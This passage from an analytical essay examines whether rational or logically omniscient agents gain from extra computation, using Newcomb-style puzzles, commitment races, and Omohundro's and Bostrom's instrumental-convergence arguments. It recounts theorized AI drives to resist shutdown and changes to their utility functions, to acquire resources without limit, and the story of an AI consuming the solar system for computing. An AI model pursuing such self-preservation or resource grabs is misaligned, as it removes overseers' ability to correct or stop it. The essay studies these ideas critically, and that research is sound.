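An agent that can commit itself before calculating the digit should commit to paying, which has an expected value of 4,950. Suppose it instead calculates first and then does whatever seems best. If the digit is even, it refuses, because paying would only lose it 100. If the digit is odd, the predictor knows it would have refused to pay on an even digit and pays it nothing. The free calculation has lowered its expected value from 4,950 to 0.

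Good's proof fails here because it relies on choosing the best action for each result separately. This is valid only if the payoff after one result doesn't depend on what the agent would do after another. Here, the payoff when the digit is odd depends entirely on what the agent would do if it were even.

Partial calculation can have the same effect. If $q$ is the agent's probability that the digit is even, committing to pay is worth $10{,}000(1-q) - 100q$, which is positive when $q$ is below about 0.99. If a fast program that is right 99.5% of the time reports that the digit is even, the agent no longer wants to commit. A logically omniscient agent loses nothing by calculating, because it knew the parity from the start.

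*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* discusses a similar problem, which it credits to Wei Dai. The agent must choose a decision algorithm before it has the resources to calculate the digit. If it thinks odd and even are equally likely then, it will probably want an algorithm that still pays after seeing a proof that the digit is even.

In a comment on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, one reader objects that the problem isn't well defined. If the digit is odd, there is no fact about what the agent would have done after verifying that it was even, because a correct verification would have shown that it was odd.

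The predictor could avoid this problem by running a copy of the agent's program with the result of the calculation replaced by "even". But an agent that knows about such copies can't be sure that its own result is genuine. It might then pay because it could be the copy, and the case would no longer show that knowing the digit does harm. The predictor could instead choose the digit's position at random and ask what the agent would do at a position where the digit is even. This question has a clear answer, but part of the agent's uncertainty is then about an ordinary fact, the position, as with the stranger's secret digit.

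### Simulating the predictor

In Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

An agent that can't work out the prediction may decide that the predictor has foreseen its choice, and so take only the opaque box. A stronger agent can simulate the predictor and learn what is in the box. Whether the box is full or empty, taking both boxes yields 1,000 more, so the stronger agent takes both. A predictor that understands how this agent reasons will leave the opaque box empty. The stronger agent gets 1,000, while the weaker one gets 1,000,000.

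*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* credits this problem to Gary Drescher and studies two formal versions, in which the agent and the predictor both search for proofs. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions leads to the highest possible payoff, then the next highest, and so on, and takes the first action for which it finds such a proof. One side can search proofs of any length in Peano arithmetic, while the other can search only up to a fixed length but works in set theory, whose axioms imply that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true.

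When the predictor has the unlimited search, the agent can prove that it will take one box if and only if the predictor proves that it will. It takes one box and gets 1,000,000. When the agent has the unlimited search, it can trace the predictor's whole calculation and prove what is in the box, so it takes both boxes. The predictor can prove that the agent will do this, so it leaves the box empty.

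These versions don't isolate the effect of computing power, because the agent with the longer search also has the weaker axioms. A commenter on the post notes that this agent can't prove the predictor's axioms are consistent, so taking both boxes may be the right choice for it.

### Blaming the decision theory

One reply is that the agent's decision theory is at fault, because a rational agent wouldn't suffer these losses. Evidential decision theory values an action by what the action is evidence for, while causal decision theory values it by what it would bring about. Skyrms modifies Newcomb's problem by offering the agent a free look inside the opaque box and warning it that the predictions are just as accurate for people who get this offer. An agent that follows evidential decision theory would take both boxes after looking, whatever it saw. It regards taking both boxes as evidence that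 the opaque box is empty, so it refuses to look. An agent that follows causal decision theory takes both boxes whether or not it looks, so looking does it no harm. Skyrms concludes that Good's theorem fails for evidential decision theory but holds for causal decision theory.

The causal agent isn't better off, however. The only reason it loses nothing by looking is that it was going to take both boxes anyway, and so would probably have found the opaque one empty.

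Schwarz also gives cases where free information is harmful under causal decision theory. In one, the agent must choose between a black box and a white box, and can first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. If a reliable predictor expected it to look, the black box contains \$1 and the white box is empty. Otherwise, the white box contains \$2 and the black box is empty. The agent initially thinks the two predictions are equally likely. If it doesn't look, it will conclude that the predictor expected this and take the white box, which is worth \$1 on average by its initial probabilities. If it looks, it will conclude that it was expected to look and take the black box, which is worth \$0.50 on the same basis. The weather is irrelevant to the boxes, so the same figures would apply if the agent calculated a digit of π instead.

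In another of Schwarz's cases, a psychologist has put \$1 in whichever box she thinks the agent would pick without any evidence. The agent is confident she is right, so it expects to get \$1 by picking without evidence. If it reads a note that is 90% likely to name the right box, it will follow the note and expect only \$0.90.

A more promising remedy is for the agent to choose a complete policy before it thinks and then keep to it. In the mugging, it can then calculate the digit as often as it likes, because the result won't change whether it pays. Ahmed and Salow defend the related principle that an agent should make its action depend on the answer to a question whenever it can do so for free. The agent doesn't need to learn the answer, because it could program a computer to find the answer and act on it. One possible instruction is to do the same thing whatever the answer is, so the extra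 options can't make the agent worse off. "Pay if the digit is even" is one of the instructions available in the mugging. The reply is therefore right that the agent loses in the mugging by choosing again after the calculation, not by calculating.

But the agent has to choose its policy using the probabilities it has before it thinks, which may be poor. Suppose another predictor asks for 100 if $17 \times 23 = 391$, and would have paid 10,000 if the product were anything else. An agent that hasn't done the multiplication, and is only 98% sure of the answer, would commit to paying. It would then lose 100 because of a possibility that a minute's arithmetic would have ruled out. The agent should obviously do some thinking before it commits, but the remedy doesn't specify how much.

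Wheeler reports a common view among Bayesians that apparent exceptions to Good's theorem all involve a hidden cost of learning. On this view, the calculation in the mugging costs the agent 4,950, because making it gives up a valuable commitment. This preserves the theorem but makes it harder to apply. An agent can't conclude that a computation is free just because it uses no time or electricity, since the agent also has to know who might be predicting its behavior.

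### Committing before thinking

If committing early is so useful, several agents may want to commit first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that agents who choose entirely by expected consequences could end up racing to commit. His simplest example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve.

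Thinking can be a disadvantage in these races. Suppose two agents, A and B, each demand a share of 10, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than 10. B will demand 5 unless it learns something about A. If B can work out what A has done, A can commit to demanding 8, and B's best response is to demand 2. If B can't, A does best to demand 5. B therefore gets 2 if it can predict A and 5 if it can't.

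The order that matters is the order in which the agents learn about each other, which may differ from the order of events in time. Each agent has a reason to commit before it thinks about what the other will do. If both commit to demanding 8, both get nothing. Kokotajlo worries that AI systems might make such commitments while they still know too little. For example, they might resolve to punish any unfair demand when they have slightly different ideas of what is fair.

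B can protect itself by sometimes refusing. If A demands 8 and B accepts with a probability just below 5/8, A expects slightly less than 5, so it gains nothing by demanding more than half. But B expects only about 1.25 against such a demand, when it could have had 2 by giving in. B must keep to this policy even after it learns that A won't back down, so B too relies on a commitment. The policy also depends on what B considers fair. If A sincerely thinks it deserves 6 and B thinks 5 is fair, B refuses at least one time in six, and both then get nothing.

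Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a serious problem, and there is no agreed solution. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed one, but its author soon found a potentially fatal flaw. The author now claims only that the proposal would keep a small conflict between two commitments from turning into a disaster.

### Reasoning that the agent expects to go wrong

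An agent can also have good reason to avoid free computation when no one is predicting its behavior. Skyrms's example is Ulysses, who believes the sirens' song will make him stop thinking that the rocks are dangerous. Even if he supposes that he will later give the danger a probability below 0.1, he now gives it a higher one. So he tries to avoid hearing the song and makes sure he can't act on it if he does.

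A bookmaker could exploit such a change of mind. Suppose Ulysses now gives a probability of 0.9 to the rocks being dangerous, and everyone knows the song will lower this to 0.05. The bookmaker sells him a ticket for 0.90 that pays 1 if the rocks are dangerous, then buys it back for 0.05 after the song. Ulysses loses 0.85 whether or not the rocks are dangerous. He can avoid this by refusing the ticket or making sure he can't sell it later.

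Longer reasoning can mislead an agent in a similar way. Huang and colleagues found that it sometimes makes language models less accurate. An agent that had evidence of this effect in its own reasoning, and couldn't distinguish its good revisions from its bad ones, would have a reason to stop early even if further tokens were free.

Thinking might also change what the agent wants. Good's proof uses the same utilities before and after the observation, so it doesn't cover this case. In the π bet, suppose there is a probability $p$ that thinking about the digit changes the agent's goals, and that it then does something its present goals rate at −10. The free calculation is then worth $0.8(1-p) - 10p$, which is negative if $p$ is above about 7.4%. If a separate calculator found the digit instead, and reading the result carried no such risk, the agent would gain the full 0.8.

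## Computation as a productive resource

The proof that a computation has no value to an omniscient agent assumes that the only effect of running a program is that the agent learns the output. Real computers can also control machinery, produce files that other people can use, and be sold. An omniscient agent may want a computer for any of these reasons, so the proof shows only that computation has no value to it as an aid to deliberation.

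### A test for the two roles

We can test why an agent wants a computer by supposing that someone offers to tell it, for free, everything the computer would output. If the agent would still want the computer, it wants it at least partly for what the machine does in the world. Otherwise, it wanted the computer only for what it could learn.

The ordinary agent in the π bet would pay up to 0.8 to have the digit calculated, but nothing if it already knew the digit. By contrast, an agent that wants a computer to heat a greenhouse would still want it after learning all of its output. Bostrom makes the related point, in discussing cognitive enhancement, that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for intelligence of its own.

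The test works only if the agent receives the outputs as knowledge and not as objects. The bookmaker in the earlier example pays only customers who have a printout of the full calculation. If we gave the agent the printout, it would no longer need the computer, and we would wrongly conclude that it had wanted to learn something. The agent must also receive the outputs before it needs to act on them.

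An omniscient agent that knows the program and its input gains nothing from being told the output. If it is still willing to pay for the computer, it wants the computer as a productive resource. (If it doesn't know the input, it may want the machine as a source of evidence, like a thermometer.)

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives a more general test of this kind. An agent that chose action $a$ over $a'$ intended to cause an outcome by doing $a$ if $a'$ would have been just as good for the agent had it been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In the paper's example, Alice waters her plants but wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway, so she waters them in order to make them grow. In the case of the computer, $a$ is buying it, $a'$ is not buying it, and the outcome is that the agent knows the outputs.

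### Why an omniscient agent might buy computers

An agent's utility may depend on which computations take place. Bostrom imagines an AI whose only final goal is to calculate decimal places of π forever. If this agent were omniscient, it would know every digit already, but it would still need machines to carry out the calculations. An agent that values simulated lives is in the same position. It knows everything that would happen in each life, but in the idealized model it knows this without any process of working it out, so nobody lives the life until a machine runs it. (A bounded agent might have to simulate a life in full detail to predict it, and would then already have run it.)

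Other people's limits can also give the agent a reason to buy a computer. An omniscient agent does not need one to sell the prime factors of a large number, because it can write them down and the customer can check them by multiplication. A computer would be useful if the agent wanted to sell an animated film. The agent knows the colour of every dot in every frame, but nobody can watch the film until the frames have been produced. A two-hour film at 24 frames a second has 172,800 frames, which a computer can produce from a much shorter description.

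The agent may also be unable to send instructions fast enough. Suppose it runs a factory with 100 machines, each of which needs a new setting every minute and earns 0.1 in any minute when its setting is right. The agent knows all the right settings but can send only one a minute, so it earns 0.1 a minute, or 1,000 in 10,000 minutes. Suppose also that a short program can generate all the settings, and that the agent needs 500 minutes to send this program to a computer that can control every machine at once. If the factory earns nothing in that time, it earns 10 a minute for the remaining 9,500 minutes, or 95,000. The computer is therefore worth 94,000, although the agent learns nothing from it. A faster connection to the machines would be worth even more, because the agent wouldn't have to spend time sending the program.

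*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) suggests a similar way to represent computational resources in its model, whose agent Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe as more or less omniscient. The agent's actions would normally have effects only every hundred turns, but certain resources would let it act more often. They call this "somewhat ad hoc". It gives the agent a reason to want faster hardware, but only to act more often, since its choices are already the best available.

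An agent may want a computer for two further reasons that have little to do with computing. If it can buy a computer for 50 and sell it for 60, it gains 10 without switching it on. It may also want to keep a computer away from a rival. Suppose a competitor that isn't omniscient could use the only machine on the market to win 30 worth of the agent's business. The agent would pay up to 30 for the machine and could then leave it unused. Destroying the machine would protect the agent's business equally well.

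A logically omniscient agent may have reasons to acquire more resources without having any reason to acquire more computers. Bostrom describes an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using extra resources to check that it had succeeded, since each test makes a mistake slightly less likely. A logically omniscient agent might do this too, because it could still be uncertain how many paperclips were on the table. But it would want more cameras and scales rather than more processors, because it would immediately know what every reading implied.

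### Settling the Riemann hypothesis

The best-known story about an AI that seeks computing power concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Benson-Tilsen and Soares credit the computer scientist Marvin Minsky with speculating that an AI trying to prove the hypothesis might consume the Earth to build supercomputers that could search for proofs more efficiently. The Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says only that the idea possibly comes from him. In Yudkowsky's version, from *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for computing, and kills everyone in the process.

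Minsky's story makes sense for a bounded agent, which may need a great deal of computing to find a proof. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that a staff member asked an unreleased version of the language model Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. In one session Claude tried 650 ideas without success, and in a second it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens of output. Mathematicians measure progress on the hypothesis partly by the share of the relevant points proven to lie where all of them would lie if it were true. Claude did not find a proof, but it raised this share from 41.6% to 67.2%.

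In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checking programs, which accepted it. A bounded agent that had to prove the hypothesis could now copy this proof and would no longer need supercomputers to search for one.

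An omniscient agent would never have needed them. If a proof exists, the agent already knows it and only has to write it down. If no proof exists, it knows that too, while a bounded agent might go on searching for ever. The two kinds of agent differ in what they need for some goals but not for others:

| Goal | What a bounded agent may need | What an omniscient agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Know whether the hypothesis is true | Computers to search for a proof | Nothing |
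| Print a proof | Computers to search for a proof, and a printer | A printer |
| Convince mathematicians | Computers to search for a proof, and computers for the mathematicians to check it | Computers for the mathematicians to check it |
| Run a search through all possible proofs up to a given length | Computers to run the search | Computers to run the search |

Printing the proof could still be a large job. At one line per second, the agent would need about 197 days to print Alpöge's proof, so it might want a faster way to write. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge also tried to produce a version that people could read, which ran to more than 250,000 pages. But an omniscient agent would know the shortest proof, which may be far shorter. To be as sure as possible of success, it might also use a lot of material for spare printers and guards,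 but it would have no reason to turn that material into supercomputers.

Printing a proof isn't enough to convince mathematicians, because they aren't omniscient and have to check it. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) notes that no human could reasonably check all 17 million lines by hand. It adds that the Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it awards its million-dollar prize. An omniscient agent that wanted the prize would therefore have a reason to give its readers computers, unless it knew a proof short enough for them to check by hand.

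The omniscient agent has a use for a computer the size of the Earth only if its goal is to run the search itself. An alphabet of 50 symbols allows about $10^{170}$ texts of 100 symbols, far more than any such computer could examine. An agent whose utility rose with every text it checked would want as many machines as it could get, even though it already knew every result. A designer who wanted a proof might create this goal by accident if she rewarded a system for each candidate proof it examined.

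Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention Minsky's story in their introduction, but later say that incentives to acquire computing power may apply only to bounded agents. That is correct for computing power used to find the proof. An omniscient agent may still want computers, but only because of its particular goal or circumstances.

### One purchase with two reasons

A computer can serve both roles at once. The agent in the earlier example, which bets on digits of π, can check three digits an hour. A machine that can check six would raise the agent's earnings by 2.4 an hour. If the machine also had time to run a program for a neighbour who pays 1 an hour, it would be worth 3.4 an hour to the agent, which would rent it at any lower price.

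Suppose we now tell the agent the three extra digits each hour for free. Alternatively, we leave it to find the digits itself but pay it the neighbour's 1 an hour whether or not it has the machine. Whether it still rents the machine depends on the price:

| Rent per hour | With neither gift | With the digits free | With the neighbour's payment guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Rents | Rents | Rents |
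| 2 | Rents | Declines | Rents |
| 3 | Rents | Declines | Declines |

At a rent of 3, the agent needs both benefits to justify renting the machine, so it declines if it receives either gift. At a rent of 2, the digits justify the rent even without the neighbour's payment. At a rent of 0.5, either benefit alone justifies the rent, so the agent declines only if it receives both gifts.

Ward and colleagues refined their definition to handle actions with several reasons. Their example is a donor who wants to help people, look good to her friends and pay less tax, and who wouldn't give for any one of these reasons alone. She also gets a newsletter, which is only a side effect. They look for a set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make the alternative just as good, and require that no smaller part of it would do so. For the betting agent, this definition counts both benefits as intended at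 rents of 0.5 and 3, but only the digits at a rent of 2.

The test's yes-or-no answer therefore depends partly on the price. The amount the agent would still pay once it had the outputs is more informative. In this example, it would pay up to 1 an hour whatever the rent, as would an omniscient agent with the same neighbour.

Even this question doesn't always divide the value neatly. Suppose a bounded agent values a printed proof at 10 and needs a certain machine both to find the proof and to print it. The machine is worth 10 to the agent. It is still worth 10 if we tell the agent the proof, because the agent needs the machine for printing, or if we instead give the agent a printer, because the agent needs the machine for searching. Each role seems to account for the whole value, so it makes no sense to ask how much of the 10 belongs to each.

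### What an observer can infer

An observer who sees an agent buy a computer usually can't tell which role explains the purchase. An agent that gains 3.4 an hour from better bets will pay the same rents as one that gains 3.4 an hour from selling computer time. Watching the machine run may not help either, because a program that searches for proofs looks the same whether its owner wants a proof or wants the search itself.

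To separate the roles, the observer has to intervene, for example by supplying the outputs and seeing whether the agent keeps buying. Ward and colleagues define a version of intention that relies only on such experiments. They prove that it matches the agent's actual reasons if the agent finds the best response to any change in its environment and departs from its original behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Bounded agents don't generally meet the first condition.

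One problem is that an agent may act out of habit. Ward and colleagues discuss an agent trained on the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the far right of the level. When researchers placed a coin directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and carried on to the end. Similarly, an agent that had learned to acquire computers because they improved its decisions might keep acquiring them after someone had given it all the answers. An observer would then wrongly conclude that it wanted them for production.

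A bounded agent may also be unable to recognize a right answer. If someone gave it a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was 17 million lines long, it might buy computers to check it. To an observer, the agent would then seem to want the computers for something other than learning, even though it only wanted to learn whether the proof was right. To avoid this mistake, the observer would have to give the agent answers it already had reason to trust.

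The experiment can also change more than the observer intended. Ward and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Taken at face value, their definition implies that GPT-4 translated the text to teach the user how to make the explosive. More likely, the added sentence drew attention to the text's subject. Similarly, an agent might stop buying computers after an offer of free answers because the offer showed that someone was watching what it bought.

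## Cognitive enhancement in informal arguments about AI goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known arguments that AI systems would want to reason better. Both argued mainly in ordinary prose, so we have to work out which of their premises apply to any rational agent and which only to agents with limited computing power.

### Omohundro's argument from self-improvement to rationality

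Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* that self-improvement leads AI systems towards a single design, the expected-utility agent, which he calls the rational economic agent. This design comes from John von Neumann's work on the foundations of economics.

A system that pursues a goal may be able to change its own software or hardware as well as act on the world. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, points out that such a change affects everything the system does afterwards. If a better algorithm lets a chess program win one more game in every hundred, and the program will play a million games, that single change brings 10,000 extra wins. He therefore expects powerful systems to be strongly motivated to improve themselves, and to treat any barrier their designers set up as a problem to solve. Omohundro (2008) compares this to water finding a way downhill.

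In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) predicts which changes a system would make by looking at its vulnerabilities, which are anything that uses up its resources with no benefit by its own standards. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley could drive in circles forever without gaining anything. Someone else might accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. An agent with no vulnerabilities must behave as a rational economic agent, according to a theorem that Omohundro adapts from von Neumann and later writers. Evolution removes only the weaknesses that animals run into, and Omohundro gives the example of a bird that spent a month attacking its reflection in a car bumper. A self-improving system can look for its weaknesses before anything exposes them.

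Omohundro then derives four drives that a rational economic agent would have: to use its resources efficiently, preserve itself, acquire more resources and find new ways to increase its utility. An agent follows these drives unless its goals give it a reason not to. Using resources efficiently includes using better algorithms, so the first drive covers much of what Bostrom later called cognitive enhancement.

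Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, gives a mathematical rule for efficiency. Suppose a system divides a fixed amount of memory between two programs to minimize their total running time. At the best division, a little more memory would save the same amount of time in either program. If the programs take $100/s_1$ and $400/s_2$ seconds with $s_1$ and $s_2$ units of memory, and there are 30 units to share, the system should give them 10 and 20. They then take 30 seconds in total, compared with about 33 for an equal split. One more unit of memory would save about a second, so the system can use the same calculation to work out what extra memory is worth.

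Omohundro treats thinking as another use of resources. He says a system won't think forever about how to think, because at some point acting has a higher expected utility than thinking further, and that this follows directly from the economic model. But in von Neumann's model thinking takes no time and has no value, so the agent should always act at once. The model can give a different stopping point only if it includes logical uncertainty and accounts for the time or resources that computing uses. Finding that stopping point then also takes computation.

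### Whether a fully rational agent would still improve itself

The rational economic agent's beliefs obey the rules of probability, so it is logically omniscient and gains nothing from better reasoning. If self-improvement turned a system into such an agent, the system would lose its drive to reason better.

In the Singularity Summit talk, Omohundro said that any system that acts rationally will want to improve itself. In slides for a later talk, Omohundro (2011) wrote that every limited AI will want to, but that fully rational systems "have no need".

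The slides also list four theorems about rational systems. Such systems won't change their utility functions, will resist others' attempts to change them, will resist shutdown and will seek more resources. Self-improvement isn't on the list. The theorems assume that the mind is external to its environment, like AIXI, and that it lowers its utility by modifying itself. Under these assumptions, a fully rational system should leave its reasoning alone, because a change would lower its utility without improving its choices.

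Omohundro's main example is a rational chess robot whose utility is the sum of the ratings of the opponents it beats. He expects the robot to want better algorithms because they would improve its play. But a fully rational robot would already choose the best moves. It would still want to stay switched on, gain resources and make copies of itself, because these would let it play more games.

A physical machine that reasoned perfectly but used energy to do so could still have part of the efficiency drive. Suppose the machine uses 10 units of energy an hour, and a new algorithm would make the same choices with 6. The machine should be willing to give up as much as 4 units an hour to get the algorithm. But this wouldn't give it a reason to add processors, and it might need fewer.

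#### The best mind within given limits

Omohundro accepts that full rationality takes too much computing, so he also models systems that are as good as their limits allow. A fully rational designer chooses a mind $M$ from a class $C$ of minds that fit within certain limits on time and memory:

$$M^{*} = \arg\max_{M \in C} E(U \mid M)$$

Here $E(U \mid M)$ is the expected utility of letting $M$ choose the actions, calculated with the designer's own utilities and probabilities. This is close to Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality. With very little computing power, the best mind takes the same action every time. As computing power increases, it may respond to what it senses, then learn, deliberate, reason about its own reasoning and finally redesign itself.

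How much computation is useful to an agent depends on its environment. In Omohundro's simplest example, an agent on a line finds food at the left end and electric shocks at the right. Always moving left is the best policy, so an agent that does this is fully rational in that world without thinking.

This model doesn't support the claim that every limited AI will want to improve itself, because self-improvement appears only near the top of Omohundro's scale, in systems with enough computing power to model themselves. If the food moved around, the agent that always goes left would do badly, and its designer would have a reason to give it more computing power, but the agent has no way to represent a better version of itself.

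Omohundro conjectures that self-improving minds converge on good approximations to the best mind for their computing resources. A system that reached this point would already have the best program its machine could run, so it would gain nothing from rewriting itself further. It might still gain a lot from a better machine, so it could have a drive for more hardware that a fully rational agent would lack. Omohundro treats actions that increase computing resources as an extension of his model.

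### Bostrom's premises

Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. People don't have a drive to file their tax returns, he notes, although filing them helps with many goals. His argument for cognitive enhancement takes only a few sentences, but it relies on these premises:

- Better reasoning tends to improve an agent's decisions.
- Better decisions make an agent more likely to achieve its final goals.
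- This holds for a wide range of goals and situations.
- An intelligent agent is likely to recognize what would help it, and to pursue it.

The premise that better reasoning improves decisions requires a bounded agent, because an omniscient agent already makes the best decisions its evidence allows. The premise that the agent recognizes this benefit is easier to defend for an omniscient agent. A bounded agent may have no model of how an upgrade would change its choices, like the betting agent that predicts it will always check three digits an hour. The argument therefore needs an agent that is limited enough to gain from better reasoning but knows enough about its limits to recognize the gain.

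Bostrom thinks more intelligent agents are more likely to recognize their instrumental reasons, so he concentrates on superintelligent ones. But as an agent becomes more intelligent, it may have less to gain from further cognitive enhancement. For example, if agents are offered ten bets an hour on digits of π, a fast enough machine could earn another 5.6 an hour for an agent that can check three, but only another 0.8 for one that can check nine. A superintelligent agent might still face problems far beyond its abilities, and Bostrom's argument depends on there being such problems.

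#### Bostrom's qualifications

Bostrom says that some kinds of rationality may be useless to an agent, and his example weakens Omohundro's argument about vulnerabilities. An agent with incoherent probabilities can lose money to a clever bookmaker. But if it doesn't expect to meet one, or never bets, it has little to lose, and its incoherence may save it mental effort. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone will exploit an inconsistency and take $50. The expected loss is $0.50, so the agent should leave the inconsistency alone if removing it costs $1. Omohundro allows for this by saying that a system will remove its irrationalities if doing so doesn't take too many resources, but the system may then stop well short of full rationality.

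An agent may also prefer to be less intelligent if intelligence takes too much time, effort or storage. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. An agent with reliable expert advisers may not need to reason well itself, because they can reason for it. Other agents may have goals that involve not knowing certain facts, or strategic reasons to stay ignorant.

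Bostrom's strongest claim is about an agent that could become the first superintelligence and then shape the future as it liked. He says such an agent would place a very high value on cognitive enhancement if its goals were fairly unbounded. For example, if success were worth a million and an upgrade raised the chance of success from 40% to 45%, the upgrade would be worth 50,000. This case also requires an agent with bounded reasoning, because the agent isn't yet superintelligent and could become so by improving its reasoning.

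#### The footnote on the value of information

In a footnote, Bostrom gives the usual formula for the value of information. He warns that it relies on idealized assumptions that often don't hold, including that knowledge has no value for its own sake and that other agents can't see into the agent's mind.

Both terms of the formula assume that the agent makes the best possible decision with the information it has, so better reasoning can't improve its decisions. Bostrom doesn't mention this idealization, although it is the one that matters most for cognitive enhancement. In the main text, he says agents will value information for reasons similar to their reasons for valuing cognitive enhancement. But in the standard model, better reasoning has no value even when information is very valuable.

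### What Bostrom's agents would do with more computers

Bostrom lists better technology and more resources as separate instrumental goals, and computing appears under both. A software agent might want more efficient algorithms so that its mind runs faster on the same hardware, which helps its decisions only if thinking takes time. His uses for extra resources include computers for thinking and computers as productive resources:

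| Use for extra resources | Would an omniscient agent want it? |
|---|---|
| Computers that calculate better ways to use resources | No |
| Computers that run the agent faster | Only if it could then act faster |
| Computers that run the agent for longer | Yes, if it still had things to do |
| Computers that run simulated lives | Yes, if it valued those lives |
| Backup systems and defences | Yes, if it faced threats |

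Both roles appear in Bostrom's example of a superintelligence that cares only about a small region, such as its home planet. He argues that it would still gather resources from the rest of the universe, partly to build computers that work out how to use the region's resources better and partly to defend the region. He expects extra resources to keep getting easier to acquire, so the superintelligence could go on gathering them indefinitely even if each addition helped much less than the one before.

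An omniscient agent might do this for the defences, but not for the calculations. A bounded agent would also have no use for the calculations once it was certain it had the best plan. But a planet allows so many possible plans that the agent might never be certain.

### Sharadin's objection

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin questions Bostrom's step from what is useful for many goals to what agents have reason to do. Sharadin accepts the common view that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it promotes one of its goals. But he argues that Bostrom also needs to explain what "promotes" means, and that existing accounts of promotion don't support Bostrom's conclusion that almost any superintelligent agent would have reason to acquire extreme levels of resources.

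On one account, an action promotes a goal by making it more probable. It is hard to say what the action should be compared with. Suppose Artie will get a job if he writes to either the head of the department or the dean, and he will write to the dean if he doesn't write to the head. Writing to the head guarantees him the job, so it must promote his goal, even though he would be just as likely to get the job if he didn't write to the head.

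Sharadin's solution is to compare two particular actions. Doing $\varphi$ rather than $\psi$ promotes a goal $G$ if

$$P(G \mid \varphi) > P(G \mid \psi).$$

An agent then has a reason to acquire extreme resources only relative to a particular alternative. Almost any goal would be promoted by acquiring extreme resources rather than none, but Sharadin thinks this is dangerous only when the agent has no third option. A reason to acquire extreme resources rather than moderate ones would be dangerous in many more situations, but he denies that almost any goal would give an agent this reason. For example, someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now is as likely to succeed with \$1 as with \$1 million. Sharadin argues that Bostrom's conclusion also fails on a rival account, in which an action promotes a goal by making the world fit the goal better.

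Sharadin discusses physical resources, but his point also applies to computing. When there are ten bets an hour, the betting agent has a reason to get a machine that can check ten digits an hour, but no reason to prefer one that can check a million.

#### What Bostrom could reply

One could reply that most goals a superintelligent agent is likely to have would take extreme resources to achieve. Sharadin sees no reason to believe this, and adds that Bostrom's argument was supposed to work without assumptions about the agent's goals. The second objection seems too strict, because Bostrom claims only that the instrumental goals he describes are useful for a wide range of final goals. But he would still have to show that the range is wide.

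A better reply uses Bostrom's example of an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. With more resources, the agent can recheck its work and make success slightly more likely. By Sharadin's definition, any increase in the probability of success promotes a goal, so extreme resources promote this one compared with moderate ones. The same may be true of many other modest goals, though not of buying gum right now, since acquiring a fortune would take too long.

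The resulting reason may be too weak to affect what the agent does. If success is worth 100 and another check raises its probability by one in a million, the agent should run the check only if doing so sacrifices less than 0.0001 in value. Bostrom says that the agent would keep acquiring resources if doing so had no relevant downside. Sharadin thinks such reasons are probably very weak but leaves their strength out of this argument, although a prediction of what agents will do has to account for it.

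We could also state the argument without the idea of promotion. An expected-utility agent takes the best of all its options, so we don't have to choose a baseline to compare each action with. It will buy a large computer if that has a higher expected utility than buying a small one, buying none or doing anything else it can do. But this gives us no reason to expect the large computer to be the best option for most goals.

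## What the power-seeking theorems assume about computation

A power-seeking theorem is a proof that, under stated assumptions, agents with most goals choose actions that keep more options open or gain more resources. Such a proof needs a model of the agent's world and a way to count goals. The best-known theorems of this kind appear in four papers. They concern resources, options and survival, and none of them proves anything about computing power. The papers' main results also assume that the agent has a plan without having to compute it, which limits the value of a computer in these models.

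### Stripping a region for its resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares divide the universe into regions, each with its own state. In every turn the agent chooses an action for each region. It also has a pool of resources to divide among the regions, and the resources it assigns to a region determine what it can do there. An action may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility is the sum of the utilities of the regions' final states. A strategy is feasible if the agent always has the resources for its next action, and the agent simply takes the best one:

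$$A = \arg\max_{\text{feasible strategies}} U$$

Suppose the agent's utility doesn't depend on what happens in one region, and let $u$ be the most utility it can achieve without using anything from that region. If the agent can extract resources from the region without lasting loss, and these make possible a strategy worth more than $u$, then every optimal strategy takes resources from the region, because a strategy that takes nothing achieves at most $u$. A further theorem shows that an agent that does care about the region still takes the resources if the gain elsewhere is larger than any difference the region's state could make to its utility.

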